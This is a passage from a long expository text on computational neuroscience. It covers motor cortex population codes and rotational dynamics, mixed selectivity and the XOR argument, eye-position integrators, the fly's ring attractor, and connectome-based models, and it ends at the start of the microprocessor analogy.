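where P is the population vector about a tenth of a second earlier, F is the force on any external object, and a, v and x are the hand's acceleration, velocity and displacement. Todorov took m, c and s from measurements of the human arm: 1 kilogram, 10 newton-seconds per metre and 50 newtons per metre. In a typical smooth reach of 10 centimetres in half a second, speed peaks at about 0.38 metres per second and acceleration at about 2.3 metres per second squared. The velocity term then peaks at 3.8 newtons and the acceleration term at only 2.3. The vector therefore looks more like a velocity signal than an acceleration signal, even though every cell in the model drives muscles.

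The two interpretations predict different things when the hand slows down. If the population vector represented velocity, it would point along the movement until the hand stopped. In Todorov's model, it can reverse during braking if the acceleration term outweighs the others, which is more likely with a heavy load. Physiologists had recorded such reversals in a monkey moving the end of a pendulum, and the reversals became more common as the pendulum got heavier.

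Another dispute concerned curved movements. The hand lags the population vector by about 100 milliseconds in tight circles but only 30 in wide ones, and some researchers had concluded that the motor cortex is less involved in controlling straighter movements. Todorov's model produced the same pattern with a fixed delay. The researchers who had measured the delays objected that the model treats a muscle's springiness as independent of its activation, so that even an inactive muscle would pull the arm back like a large spring. This is a fair objection to one term of the model, but the muscle interpretation still accounts for cosine tuning. A successful readout therefore doesn't establish what the cells encode.

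Engineers have used readouts of this kind to control prosthetic limbs, which only requires the information to be present. Understanding what the motor cortex does also requires studying the muscles and the spinal cord. Many patterns of firing produce the same net force, so Todorov's model predicts the neurons' summed output but not the firing rate of any one cell.

### Rotating activity and its critics

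Both interpretations assume that the cells' activity represents something outside the brain, whether a direction or a muscle command. In 2012 Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues proposed in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* that this assumption is mistaken. One of their reasons was that the correlation between a cell's tuning while a monkey prepares a reach and its tuning during the reach averages nearly zero. A cell that seems to represent "left" before the movement may seem to represent "right" half a second later.

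They treated the motor cortex as a dynamical system, one whose present state largely determines what it does next:

dr/dt = f(r) + u

Here r is the list of all the cells' firing rates, u is input from elsewhere, and f is an unknown rule. Preparation sets the starting state, and the rule then generates the pattern of activity that produces the movement. Any tuning in individual cells would be incidental.

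Churchland and colleagues expected the activity to rotate, because nervous systems often produce movement with rhythms. The simplest example has two cells, whose rates x and y (measured from their averages) obey

dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx

Each rate then rises and falls in a wave, and y peaks a quarter of a cycle after x. A plot of y against x traces a circle. Recordings from a swimming leech and a walking monkey both showed this pattern. Reaching is not rhythmic, but Churchland and colleagues looked for the same pattern during reaches, in 469 single neurons from four monkeys and 364 further recordings from implanted arrays.

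For each data set, Churchland and colleagues reduced the population's activity to the six patterns that accounted for most of its variation. They then fitted a rotation to these patterns and plotted the activity on the plane where it rotated most strongly. This plane captured 28 percent of the variation on average. The activity rotated in the same direction for every reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. Neither simulated cells tuned to the hand's velocity nor recordings from the muscles showed a consistent rotation. The researchers could still reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, by adding a fast and a slow rotation and adjusting their size and timing for each reach. This makes it plausible that the cortex builds muscle commands out of rotations, but a fit with so many adjustable quantities cannot establish that it does.

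In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) re-examined one of these data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They sorted the neurons by the time of their peak firing rate and found that a wave of activity passed through the population in roughly the same order for every reach. They then averaged the early-, middle- and late-peaking thirds separately and plotted the three averages against one another, which gave curved paths much like the published ones.

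Lebedev and colleagues then simulated 218 cells that had nothing to do with movement. Each cell fired a single bump of activity one millisecond after the cell before it, with a random height for each condition. Churchland and colleagues' method produced circles for these cells too, but not when all the cells fired at once. Lebedev and colleagues concluded that the rotations offer little insight into how neurons control movement.

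The simulation did not produce circles at first, because the method subtracts each cell's average response across conditions, which leaves almost nothing if the conditions are alike. Lebedev and colleagues had to make the wave start later in some conditions or switch off the subtraction. The result still shows that rotation requires little more than a consistent firing order. But the motor cortex could still be a dynamical system, since cells in such a system would also fire in a consistent order, so the rotations, though real, are weak evidence about their cause.

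Later work has added to the possible causes of the rotations. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes them to waves of activity travelling through the cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position, while monkeys corrected for a sudden push on the arm. The rule that turns one state into the next may therefore depend partly on the arm and its sensors, not only on the recorded cells. Not every group of motor neurons shows rotations, however. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, compared the motor cortex with a neighbouring area during the same reaches and found different dynamics. This difference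 is more informative than a rotation in one area because it has to come from the areas themselves.

### Mixed selectivity and exclusive-or

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps animals follow rules and keep things in mind. Many of its cells have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to several task variables at once, often to their combination. A cell might respond to a particular picture only when the picture is shown first and only in one version of the task. Such responses long confused physiologists who were looking for cells with one clear function.

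A logical problem called exclusive-or, or XOR, shows why a brain might need them. Suppose a monkey gets juice if either a light or a tone comes on, but not if both or neither do. One cell, L, fires at rate 1 when the light is on and 0 otherwise, and another, T, does the same for the tone. A third cell reads them out by adding weighted inputs and firing if w₁L + w₂T is greater than a threshold h. To predict the juice correctly, it needs

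- w₁ > h, for the light alone
- w₂ > h, for the tone alone
- h ≥ 0, to stay silent when neither is on
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ h, to stay silent when both are on

The first two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2h, and 2h is at least as large as h because h is not negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

If we add a cell that fires only when the light and the tone are on together, a readout with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5 solves the problem.

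| Light | Tone | Combination cell | Weighted sum | Readout fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The mixing has to be nonlinear. A cell that fired at the rate L + T would also depend on both variables, but it would not help, because the readout can already compute that sum. Geometrically, the four situations are the corners of a flat square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The combination cell adds a third dimension to the population's activity, lifting one corner off the square so that a plane can separate the two pairs.

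Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) tested whether the prefrontal cortex uses mixing in this way. They analysed 237 neurons recorded in two monkeys during a memory task. The monkey saw one of four objects, then one of the remaining three, and had to remember both in order. In some blocks of trials, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first (recognition). In others, it saw a display of three objects and had to look at the two it had seen in their original order (recall). The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two versions of the task made 24 conditions.

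Rigotti and colleagues removed the kind of selectivity that physiologists usually look for by adding noise to each neuron's activity until its average response was the same in both versions of the task. They preserved the differences between individual conditions. By the usual test, none of the altered neurons carried information about the task version. A decoder reading them together could still identify the version, and it did better as the trial went on and the monkey had more to remember. The same was true of the identity of each object.

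Rigotti and colleagues then estimated the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of axes needed to place the patterns for all the conditions. With more dimensions, a simple readout can sort the conditions into two groups in more ways. There are 2²⁴ ways to sort 24 conditions, or about 16.8 million. While the monkeys remembered both objects, the estimate reached the maximum of 24 dimensions. Simulated cells that each responded to only one variable gave fewer than eight, which by the same measure allows fewer than 256 ways. The estimate of 24 is partly extrapolated, because the researchers had not recorded all the neurons at the same time and created additional ones by swapping the labels of the objects.

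Dimensionality also predicted performance. In the recall task, which had enough errors to analyse, it was lower when the monkeys made a mistake. Differences in the number of trials or in the neurons' average firing rate or variability did not explain this. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions* later reported a similar result in mice that had to combine two cues to decide which way to turn. Cells in one cortical area carried 86 percent less information about the XOR of the cues on error trials than on correct ones.

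Both results are correlations. An animal whose attention wanders might make more mistakes and have less varied neural activity, without one causing the other. To show that nonlinear mixing matters, an experimenter would have to remove it while leaving the information about each variable intact, which is much harder than silencing a cell.

### How common are mixed cells, and what are they for?

The XOR argument gives a good reason for having mixed cells, but they could exist for other reasons. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulated network of 1,000 units, 99.9 percent of which showed mixed selectivity. In such a network, called a reservoir, the units have random connections that were not designed to produce mixing, and only the readout learns the task. *Frontal cortex function as derived from hierarchical predictive coding* reports mixed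 selectivity in a model whose units signal prediction errors. Of six units in that model that tracked performance, two responded only to a cue for the rule and four responded to complicated combinations of the rule and the pictures. Mixed responses are therefore as compatible with random wiring or error signals as with a code for flexible behaviour.

Learning can also make prefrontal population codes less random. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 neurons while two monkeys learned an XOR rule, starting from the first session. Each trial showed a blue or green colour, then a square or a diamond. Only a blue square or a green diamond meant a reward. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze fixed, but over about five weeks they increasingly looked away early when no reward was coming.

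At the start, the cells responded to colour, shape and their combination in random proportions, much as the theory of random mixing predicts. By the end, the population had shifted towards cells that respond mainly to the combination. Colour and shape became harder to decode separately, the combination remained as easy to decode as before, and dimensionality fell. Wójcik and colleagues recorded new neurons in each session, so they compared different samples and did not track individual cells over time.

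Expected reward may explain part of the late pattern, since the combination of colour and shape predicts reward exactly, but a further experiment suggests that it does not explain all of it. The monkeys learned a new pair of colours, pink and khaki, that worked like the old pair. When a colour appeared, a monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming, because that also depended on the shape. Early on, a cell's preference between the old colours was unrelated to its preference between the new ones. After learning, the two preferences were correlated (r = 0.37), so the cells now responded partly to the rule that the colour signalled, not just to the colour itself.

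This seems to conflict with the 2013 result, in which more dimensions went with better performance. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Their monkeys were given one complete rule from the start and practised it for weeks, whereas many other experiments teach a task in parts or make animals switch between several tasks. Keeping every combination available is useful for solving many problems with the same information, but solving one problem repeatedly requires only the answer. If this is right, the share of mixed cells is not a fixed property of the prefrontal cortex, and recordings made only after training will be misleading.

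Counting cells with mixed selectivity is also difficult because the classification depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. A cell that responds to a blue square or a green diamond has nonlinear mixed selectivity if the variables are colour and shape. If those two stimuli signal a reward and "reward coming" is one of the variables, the same cell has pure selectivity. This supports Marr's warning about recording from cells without a clear idea of what the system needs to represent.

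Some researchers try to separate mixed responses into components. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method that breaks a single neuron's activity into a few recurring shapes, each occurring at its own times and with its own strengths. In dopamine neurons, the method separated a response to how striking an event is from a response to its value. A person typically still has to decide what each component means, and Ba asks whether the components are the true ones.

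### Is the population the right unit?

Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham (2019) and Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden (2021) used the term "population doctrine" for the view that the population is the basic unit of neural computation, in contrast to Barlow's neuron doctrine. David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) described a similar divide between what they call the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition by specific neurons and their connections, while the Hopfieldian view explains it by how the activity of whole populations changes and gives individual neurons much less importance.

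The motor and prefrontal results solidly support this view. A motor cortex cell whose preferred direction changes between preparation and movement has no fixed meaning for a label to capture. In the memory task, the altered neurons together carried information that nobody could have found by testing each one in the usual way. Barlow's first dogma might survive, because it directs attention to the interactions of cells, but the claim that each active cell stands for something as definite as a word becomes much harder to defend.

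Whittington and Dorrell object that a population description can hide differences that are visible in single cells. Researchers think place cells and grid cells serve different purposes, but the standard method for summarizing a population, which plots its activity along the few axes where it varies most, gives very similar pictures for both. For example, an animal's position on a circular track might be encoded by two cells whose firing rates follow the sine and cosine of that position, or by a hundred cells that each fire along one short stretch. Either population's activity traces a circle along its two main axes. But silencing one cell would remove information about position around the whole track in the first population, and along only one short stretch in the second. Whittington and Dorrell admit that other analyses can tell place cells from grid cells, so their example shows only that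 the choice of summary matters.

They also describe an artificial network whose algorithm can be read from single units. The network has to solve an XOR problem, but a third input also indicates the answer, with a margin that can be large or small. If the margin is large, the network uses the third input and needs two units. If it is small, the network solves the XOR with four units, one for each combination of inputs. Inspecting the units therefore shows which solution the network has learned. Brains may also tend to develop such readable units because energy is limited and firing rates cannot be negative. In this example, though, the investigators had designed the task and knew both possible solutions before they inspected the units.

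Few physiologists have to choose between describing single neurons and describing populations, since they can record many cells and still examine each one. In applying Marr's levels to brains and artificial networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) place the shape of population activity at the algorithmic level and the selectivity of single neurons at the implementation level. On that scheme, recording more cells can take an investigator from the implementation level to the algorithmic level, but not to the computational level.

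Mixed selectivity comes closest to an explanation at Marr's computational level, because the XOR argument gives a reason why a brain that follows changing rules should combine its variables. The argument rests on the mathematics of simple readouts, which theorists had worked out before Rigotti and colleagues analysed the recordings. The motor cortex has no equivalent explanation that everyone accepts. The population vector, the muscle model and the rotations describe much the same firing but differ on what it is for. Someone who knew the exact equation for the rotations could predict every cell's firing rate a tenth of a second ahead without knowing that the cells help move the arm.

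## Small circuits whose wiring is known

Researchers disagree about what motor cortex activity is for, and they have no full map of the region's connections. Recordings combined with a complete wiring diagram, called a connectome, might settle such disputes. A few small circuits let researchers test this idea, because physiologists already know what these circuits do and anatomists have traced their connections, synapse by synapse, in electron microscope images.

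### Holding the eyes still

To move the eyes from one word to the next, the brain sends the eye muscles a short burst of spikes. The tissue around the eyes is springy and would pull them back towards the middle after the burst, so the brain also has to send a steady command that keeps the muscles pulling. *Distinct neural circuits for control of movement vs. holding still* (Shadmehr, 2017) describes separate circuits for the two commands. One produces the burst, and the other, the neural integrator, turns the burst into sustained activity. The name comes from calculus, where integrating a velocity over time gives a change in position. A command to move at 200 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second adds up to 10 degrees.

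David Robinson of Johns Hopkins University argued that even this circuit defeats cell-by-cell explanation. In *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements*, published in 1991, he began with the reasons why it ought to be easy. Opposing eye muscles never contract together, and the load on them never changes. Physiologists can therefore write one equation for the firing rate of a motor neuron:

rate = R₀ + k · E + r · dE/dt

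Here E is the eye's position, dE/dt is its velocity, R₀ is a background rate, and k and r are constants. No such equation exists for an arm, whose muscles can pull against each other. The motor neurons are known to receive eye-velocity commands from three systems: a reflex that compensates for head movements, a system for tracking moving targets, and a system for jumping from one target to another.

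The cells that physiologists found just before the motor neurons each carry all three commands at once, in proportions that seem random from one cell to the next, whereas an engineer would draw three arrows meeting at the motor neurons. Here is an invented example with three of these mixed cells.

| | Reflex | Tracking | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cell B | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cell C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
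| Sum | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A motor neuron that adds up one third of each cell's signal receives every command at full strength. Infinitely many other sets of numbers would also work, so there is no particular reason why cell A responds four times as strongly to the reflex as to tracking.

In 1989, Robinson and T. J. Anastasio trained an artificial network on this task, starting with random connections and adjusting them to reduce the error in the output. The hidden units, which lie between input and output, came to carry the same kind of mixture as the real cells. A year later they trained a network on the reflex alone, for nodding and tilting movements of the head. Its hidden units responded best to rotation around axes that pointed in a variety of directions, as recordings from cats confirmed. The axes did not all lie between those of the balance organs and those of the eye muscles, where one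 might expect them. Physiologists often ask which coordinate system a neuron works in, but Robinson doubted that the question is meaningful for such cells.

The third network, which Robinson built with D. B. Arnold, learned to integrate using only the speed at which the image slipped across the retina as feedback. After training, every hidden unit carried some mixture of eye velocity and eye position, and the units closely resembled recorded integrator neurons.

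In *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992), Robinson wrote that hidden units contain only "bits and scraps of signals", and that explaining any real neural network cell by cell is "futile". He expected single units to become harder to interpret as tasks become more complex, and thought researchers might have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels of organization.

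Robinson's networks are good evidence that odd mixtures of signals need not serve a special purpose. Learning produces them because it stops at any set of connections that works, and most such sets are untidy. The networks are weaker evidence that recordings are useless, since recordings had shown which signals reach the motor neurons and where the integrator is. Robinson was equally critical of higher-level descriptions. An engineer can represent the integrator as a box with a forward path around it or as a loop with feedback, and the two diagrams have identical inputs and outputs. The trained network contained both kinds of path, so asking which diagram is correct may be pointless. Physiologists could therefore infer little about a cell's activity from the function, or about the function from the cell's activity.

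### Memory without a memory cell

A typical neuron's response fades within a fraction of a second after its input stops, but the integrator has to hold the eyes still for many seconds. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, review how "simple and forgetful units" can jointly keep a memory that none of them could keep alone. The simplest version is a single unit that excites itself:

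τ · dr/dt = −r + w · r + input

Here r is the unit's firing rate, τ is the time constant with which the rate would decay without feedback, and w is the strength of the self-excitation. When the input stops, the feedback replaces a share w of what the unit loses, so the rate decays with a longer time constant, τ/(1 − w). If τ is 0.1 seconds, a w of 0.95 gives a memory of 2 seconds, and a w of 0.995 gives 20 seconds. If w is exactly 1, the rate never decays, and the unit adds up its input perfectly. If w is above 1, the rate grows uncontrollably. A long memory therefore requires very precise feedback.

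When feedback is spread over several cells, a long memory can belong to a pattern of activity across them rather than to any one cell. Consider two cells that each excite themselves with a strength of 0.5 and each other with a strength of 0.495. If they rise and fall together, firing at the same rate, each receives total feedback of 0.995, and their activity lasts 20 seconds. If one rate is as far above its resting level as the other is below, the feedback nearly cancels, and the difference disappears in about a tenth of a second. Activity in either cell alone would last only 0.2 seconds.

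In *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, Sebastian Seung (1996) proposed that the real integrator works this way, and reinterpreted existing recordings as evidence for a line attractor. The firing rates of all the cells can be plotted together as a single point. In a line attractor, the points where the activity can rest form a line, with one point for each eye position. Activity that strays from the line quickly returns to it. A burst of velocity commands moves the activity along the line to a new resting point, where it stays and holds the eyes in their new position. The paper suggests that learning could tune the feedback precisely enough for this to work.

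This theory explains the circuit without assigning each cell a separate function. A cell's sustained firing depends on the eye's position and on the cell's share in the slow pattern, and the shares can differ in almost any way as long as the total feedback is right. Removing cells one by one would not reveal separate functions either. Suppose 100 cells all excite one another and themselves with a strength of 0.00995, for a total of 0.995. Removing any one of them would lower the total to 0.985 and shorten the memory from 20 seconds to less than 7.

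The theory also leaves much of the circuit open. In *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014) used light to disturb the integrator and compared its response with those of models. They showed that many line attractor models, with different balances of excitation and inhibition, could explain the observations. Robinson had foreseen this difficulty in 1991, when he called testing such small networks of cells a "true roadblock" because no technology could show how the cells signal to one another. Without it, he thought, physiologists would only describe what groups of cells do and not how they do it.

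### The fly's compass

Another circuit that stores a number is much easier to understand cell by cell. Many animals keep track of the direction they are facing even in the dark, and in 1990 physiologists described cells in the rat that each fire when the animal faces a particular direction. Theorists soon proposed that a ring attractor, which is a line attractor whose ends meet, could produce such cells. They imagined the cells in a circle, ordered by preferred direction, with each cell exciting its neighbours and inhibiting cells further away. Activity gathers into a single bump, since two bumps would suppress each other until only one remained. The bump can rest anywhere on the circle, so it can store any heading, and signals from the animal's turning move it around the circle.

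The circle turned out to be part of the fruit fly's anatomy, whereas in mammals it was only a way of drawing the model, because the cells are spread over several brain areas. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman studied neurons that each receive input in one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain. They fixed a fly by its head above a ball floating on air, surrounded it with a screen, and filmed the neurons, which contained a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. The picture on the screen turned as the fly turned on the ball.

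A single bump of activity moved round the doughnut as the fly turned. When the researchers replaced the single stripe on the screen with a complicated scene, there was still only one bump, no wider than before, so the neurons were not mapping the scene itself. With two identical stripes on opposite sides, the bump followed one of them and occasionally switched to the other. It also tracked the fly's turns in complete darkness, with errors that built up over time. When a fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds.

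The position of an active cell on the ring gives an angle but not a compass direction, because the offset between the bump of activity and the landmarks differed from fly to fly, and sometimes between trials with the same fly. A cell that fires when the fly faces the stripe in one trial may fire when it faces away in another. The cell's position relative to the others stays the same. A physiologist who recorded only one of these cells could easily have mistaken it for a stripe detector.

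Seelig and Jayaraman did not yet know how the neurons were connected, and they noted that properties of single cells could also explain why the activity persists. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested the ring theory by using optogenetics to create a false heading signal. When they shone a laser on one part of the ring, a new bump formed there and the old one disappeared. After the laser went off, the new bump stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The neurons were therefore part of the memory and did not just reflect activity generated elsewhere.

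Kim and colleagues also excited two places at once. Strong enough light at one always extinguished the bump at the other, as mutual suppression predicts. The bump drifted gradually through neighbouring positions. A simpler circuit in which the strongest cell wins would also keep only one bump, but that bump should sometimes jump at random to a distant position.

In one version of the ring theory, every cell's influence on the others follows a broad cosine around the whole ring. In another, excitation reaches only near neighbours and inhibition is equally strong everywhere else. The cosine version predicts that moving the bump halfway round the ring takes more force than moving it a quarter of the way, while the local version predicts no difference. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in the laser power required. That alone is weak evidence, because a difference can go undetected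 in a small sample, but the force also matched the local version's prediction and was below what the cosine version required.

Later wiring studies largely confirmed the theory. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* uses published wiring data to model one symmetric ring that keeps the activity going and another ring with asymmetric connections. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* investigated how turning shifts the bump. Theorists had proposed a network for this in 1995, but it had little experimental support. A doughnut-shaped structure by itself suggests very little about navigation, but researchers could recognize the circuit quickly because they had known for twenty years what to look for.

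### Predicting a zebrafish's eye-position cells

The integrator has no such convenient shape. Anatomists used to describe its part of the brainstem as diffuse, and neurons for eye movements are mixed with neurons for body movements. Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, mapped this region in a young zebrafish. They reconstructed 2,884 neurons and 75,163 synapses from electron microscope images, and experienced players of an online game helped correct the computer's mistakes. They started from 22 neurons that carried eye-position signals in earlier imaging of the same fish, so recordings guided the map.

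The researchers then sorted the 540 neurons most involved in feedback loops by their connections alone. The neurons fell into two groups, with connections about six times as dense within the groups as between them. One group connected mainly to neurons for body movements and the other to neurons that control the eyes. The eye group split again into one part for each eye. Naming the groups, however, required knowledge of behaviour, because the researchers had to recognize the output neurons.

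To predict activity, they built a model in which each connection's strength was proportional to its share of the synapses on the receiving cell. A synapse count does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, so they took this from earlier studies. They also multiplied all the strengths by a single factor chosen so that activity would persist. This built integration into the model, so it could not show that the circuit is an integrator, but it could predict how strongly each kind of cell would respond to eye position.

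The model predicted that cells receiving signals from the balance organs would hardly respond to eye position, that the neurons controlling the eyes would respond most, and that the other cells of the eye group would vary widely, with a few responding very strongly. Calcium imaging of other zebrafish showed the same pattern. The model also predicted two separate peaks among the neurons that control the eyes. These were not clearly visible in the data, though the experiments could not easily tell the two kinds of neuron apart. Because the wiring and the recordings came from different fish, nobody could check the prediction for any particular cell.

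The model's predictions failed when the researchers counted places where two neurons merely came close to each other instead of actual synapses. They also failed when the researchers shuffled all the connections within the eye group. But when the researchers divided the cells into two blocks and shuffled connections only within and between those blocks, the model still matched the recordings reasonably well. These results therefore depended on the arrangement of the blocks but not on most of the detail about which cell connects to which. This is expected if Robinson was right about single cells, although the test covered only the slowest parts of the circuit's activity.

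The map did lead to corrections in Seung's theory, and Seung was one of the researchers who made them. The zebrafish circuit has two slow patterns instead of the single one in a classic line attractor. Vishwanathan and colleagues suggest that one moves both eyes in the same direction and the other lets them point in different directions. The best fit also required individual units to have a time constant of about one second, ten times the value in the example above. With units that slow, feedback of 0.95 is enough for a memory of 20 seconds, so the tuning can be a little less precise.

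AZoLifeSciences' *Simplified Model Predicts Neuronal Activity in Zebrafish Gaze Control* (2024) quotes Emre Aksay, one of the project's leaders, as surprised by how much "the anatomical architecture alone" could predict. "Alone" is too strong, since the model also relied on the signs of the connections, the linear responses of the cells and the assumption that activity persists. Still, the researchers adjusted only a few parameters and got past part of Robinson's roadblock.

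### Wiring and a task in the fly's eye

In the fly's visual system, researchers can compare predictions with recordings for each type of cell, because the same types recur in columns behind the eye. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial network of 45,669 units, each corresponding to a neuron, with 64 cell types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome provided the connections and synapse counts, and studies of gene expression indicated whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers assumed that cells of the same type behave alike, which left 734 unknown parameters: the speed and resting voltage of each cell type and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types.

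To find these numbers, they assumed the circuit's task is to detect motion. They trained the network to estimate how every part of a video was moving, without using any recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best networks with results from 26 earlier studies.

Physiologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. Together, the ten networks predicted all 32 correctly, and the single best network predicted 30. The networks also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, with T4 responding to bright moving edges and T5 to dark ones, and correctly predicted that the cells feeding them do not respond selectively to direction. However, the best networks predicted the wrong sign for the response of one input cell, Tm4, to a brief flash.

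Lappalainen and colleagues also tested networks that had not been trained on the task. With the full wiring diagram but random values for the unknown parameters, the networks still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but they predicted direction selectivity poorly. A cell's preference for light or dark follows from which connections excite and which inhibit. Light activates a photoreceptor, which inhibits the next cell, so that cell prefers dark. Any cell it excites will also prefer dark, and any cell it inhibits will prefer light. Direction selectivity also depends on timing, and a wiring diagram contains no delays. Training on motion supplied those delays. Training also needed the detailed wiring, since networks given only which cell types connect with one another predicted activity poorly.

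The trained networks detect motion with a veto scheme much like the one Barlow and Levick proposed for the rabbit's retina. In a T4 cell that prefers upward motion, fast excitatory inputs come from the middle of the receptive field and slower inhibitory inputs come from higher up, so the inhibition cancels the response only to an edge moving down. This agrees with recordings from real T4 cells.

Even together, the wiring and the task did not determine a unique answer. The 50 networks fell into three clusters based on their predictions for the T4 cells that prefer upward motion. These cells preferred upward motion in one cluster, downward motion in another, and neither in the third. The correct cluster had the lowest average error on the task, at 5.297 compared with 5.316 for the cluster with the direction reversed. In the reversed networks, two types of inhibitory cell had swapped their preferences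 for light and dark. A single recording of the T4 cell's preferred direction would rule out these networks and settle the preferences of both inhibitory cell types. A few recordings can therefore reveal much more when the wiring is known.

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked partly because each neuron connects to only a few others, which leaves fewer possible mechanisms. They tested this on artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. Using only the knowledge of which units were connected, they trained new networks and compared the activity of matching units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 percent did. Adding a rough estimate of each connection's strength raised it above 0.9 in both cases. A connectome that shows only which neurons are connected may therefore be much less useful in a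 densely connected brain area.

### New predictions and an old map

The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* points out that most published models of this kind have predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings. This makes them good tests of the method but poor evidence that it can discover what an unfamiliar circuit does. Seung (2024) made riskier predictions in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*. He used the fly's wiring to predict that six little-known cell types signal the local orientation of what the fly sees and help it to see shapes, and he left the predictions for experiments to test. Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, used wiring to predict which visual features a fly navigates by. Both attempts started with some ideas about function. Seung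 was looking for orientation selectivity because Hubel and Wiesel had found it in the cat more than sixty years earlier.

Other researchers use the wiring to choose experiments. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes starting from the fly's connectome and then disturbing neurons to measure how each affects the others. Its analysis of the wiring suggests that much of the fly brain's activity might come from small, nearly independent groups of neurons. If so, experimenters could study one group at a time. Boulanger-Weill, Kämpf and colleagues (2025) imaged activity and mapped wiring in the same zebrafish, for a circuit that accumulates evidence about visual motion. Such data let researchers check a prediction for an individual cell, which was impossible in the study of the integrator.

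The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and the oldest connectome, gives the strongest reason for caution. Anatomists published its wiring in 1986. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, many researchers expected the wiring to show how signals flow, but models based on it bore little resemblance to the activity later measured in living worms. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports how signals spread between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons when experimenters activated one neuron of a pair. Predictions from the anatomy were often wrong, partly because neurons also release signalling molecules that reach other cells without a synapse, which maps of synapses leave out. The measured atlas predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on the anatomy did.

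Two later preprints found that the worm's wiring can still help predict its activity, even though the map of synapses looks very different from the map of measured influences. The worm's connectome was therefore less complete than it seemed in 1986, because it lacked some of the routes by which neurons affect one another, a problem that a computer chip's wiring diagram does not have.

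## Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

A computer chip allows a cleaner test of how much wiring and recordings can reveal together. Marr expected such a test to fail, remarking in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that someone who probes a conventional computer and records from single elements is unlikely to find out what a given element does. He thought physiologists had been lucky because the brain seemed to be organized in a way that made such recordings more informative.

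Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran the test on a simulated chip. They took the idea partly from a 2002 essay in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Lazebnik imagined biologists collecting many identical radios, shooting them at short range with metal particles, and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. He thought understanding a system means being able to fix it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, published in 2014, has a similar story about a neuropsychologist with a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few whose only fault is with video and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video but still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

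### The chip and the standard

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches with three terminals, are connected. The simulation based on this wiring diagram is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as the chip's behaviours. The games ran without player input because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick.

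Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the chip looks like, because computer science students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the parts needed to carry it out. To add two numbers, for example, these signals connect two registers, which each hold one byte, to an arithmetic unit. This unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Engineers can describe how every module's outputs depend on its inputs. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description. Their standard was lower than Marr's, since it did not require explaining why the chip should compute these things.

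### What each method found

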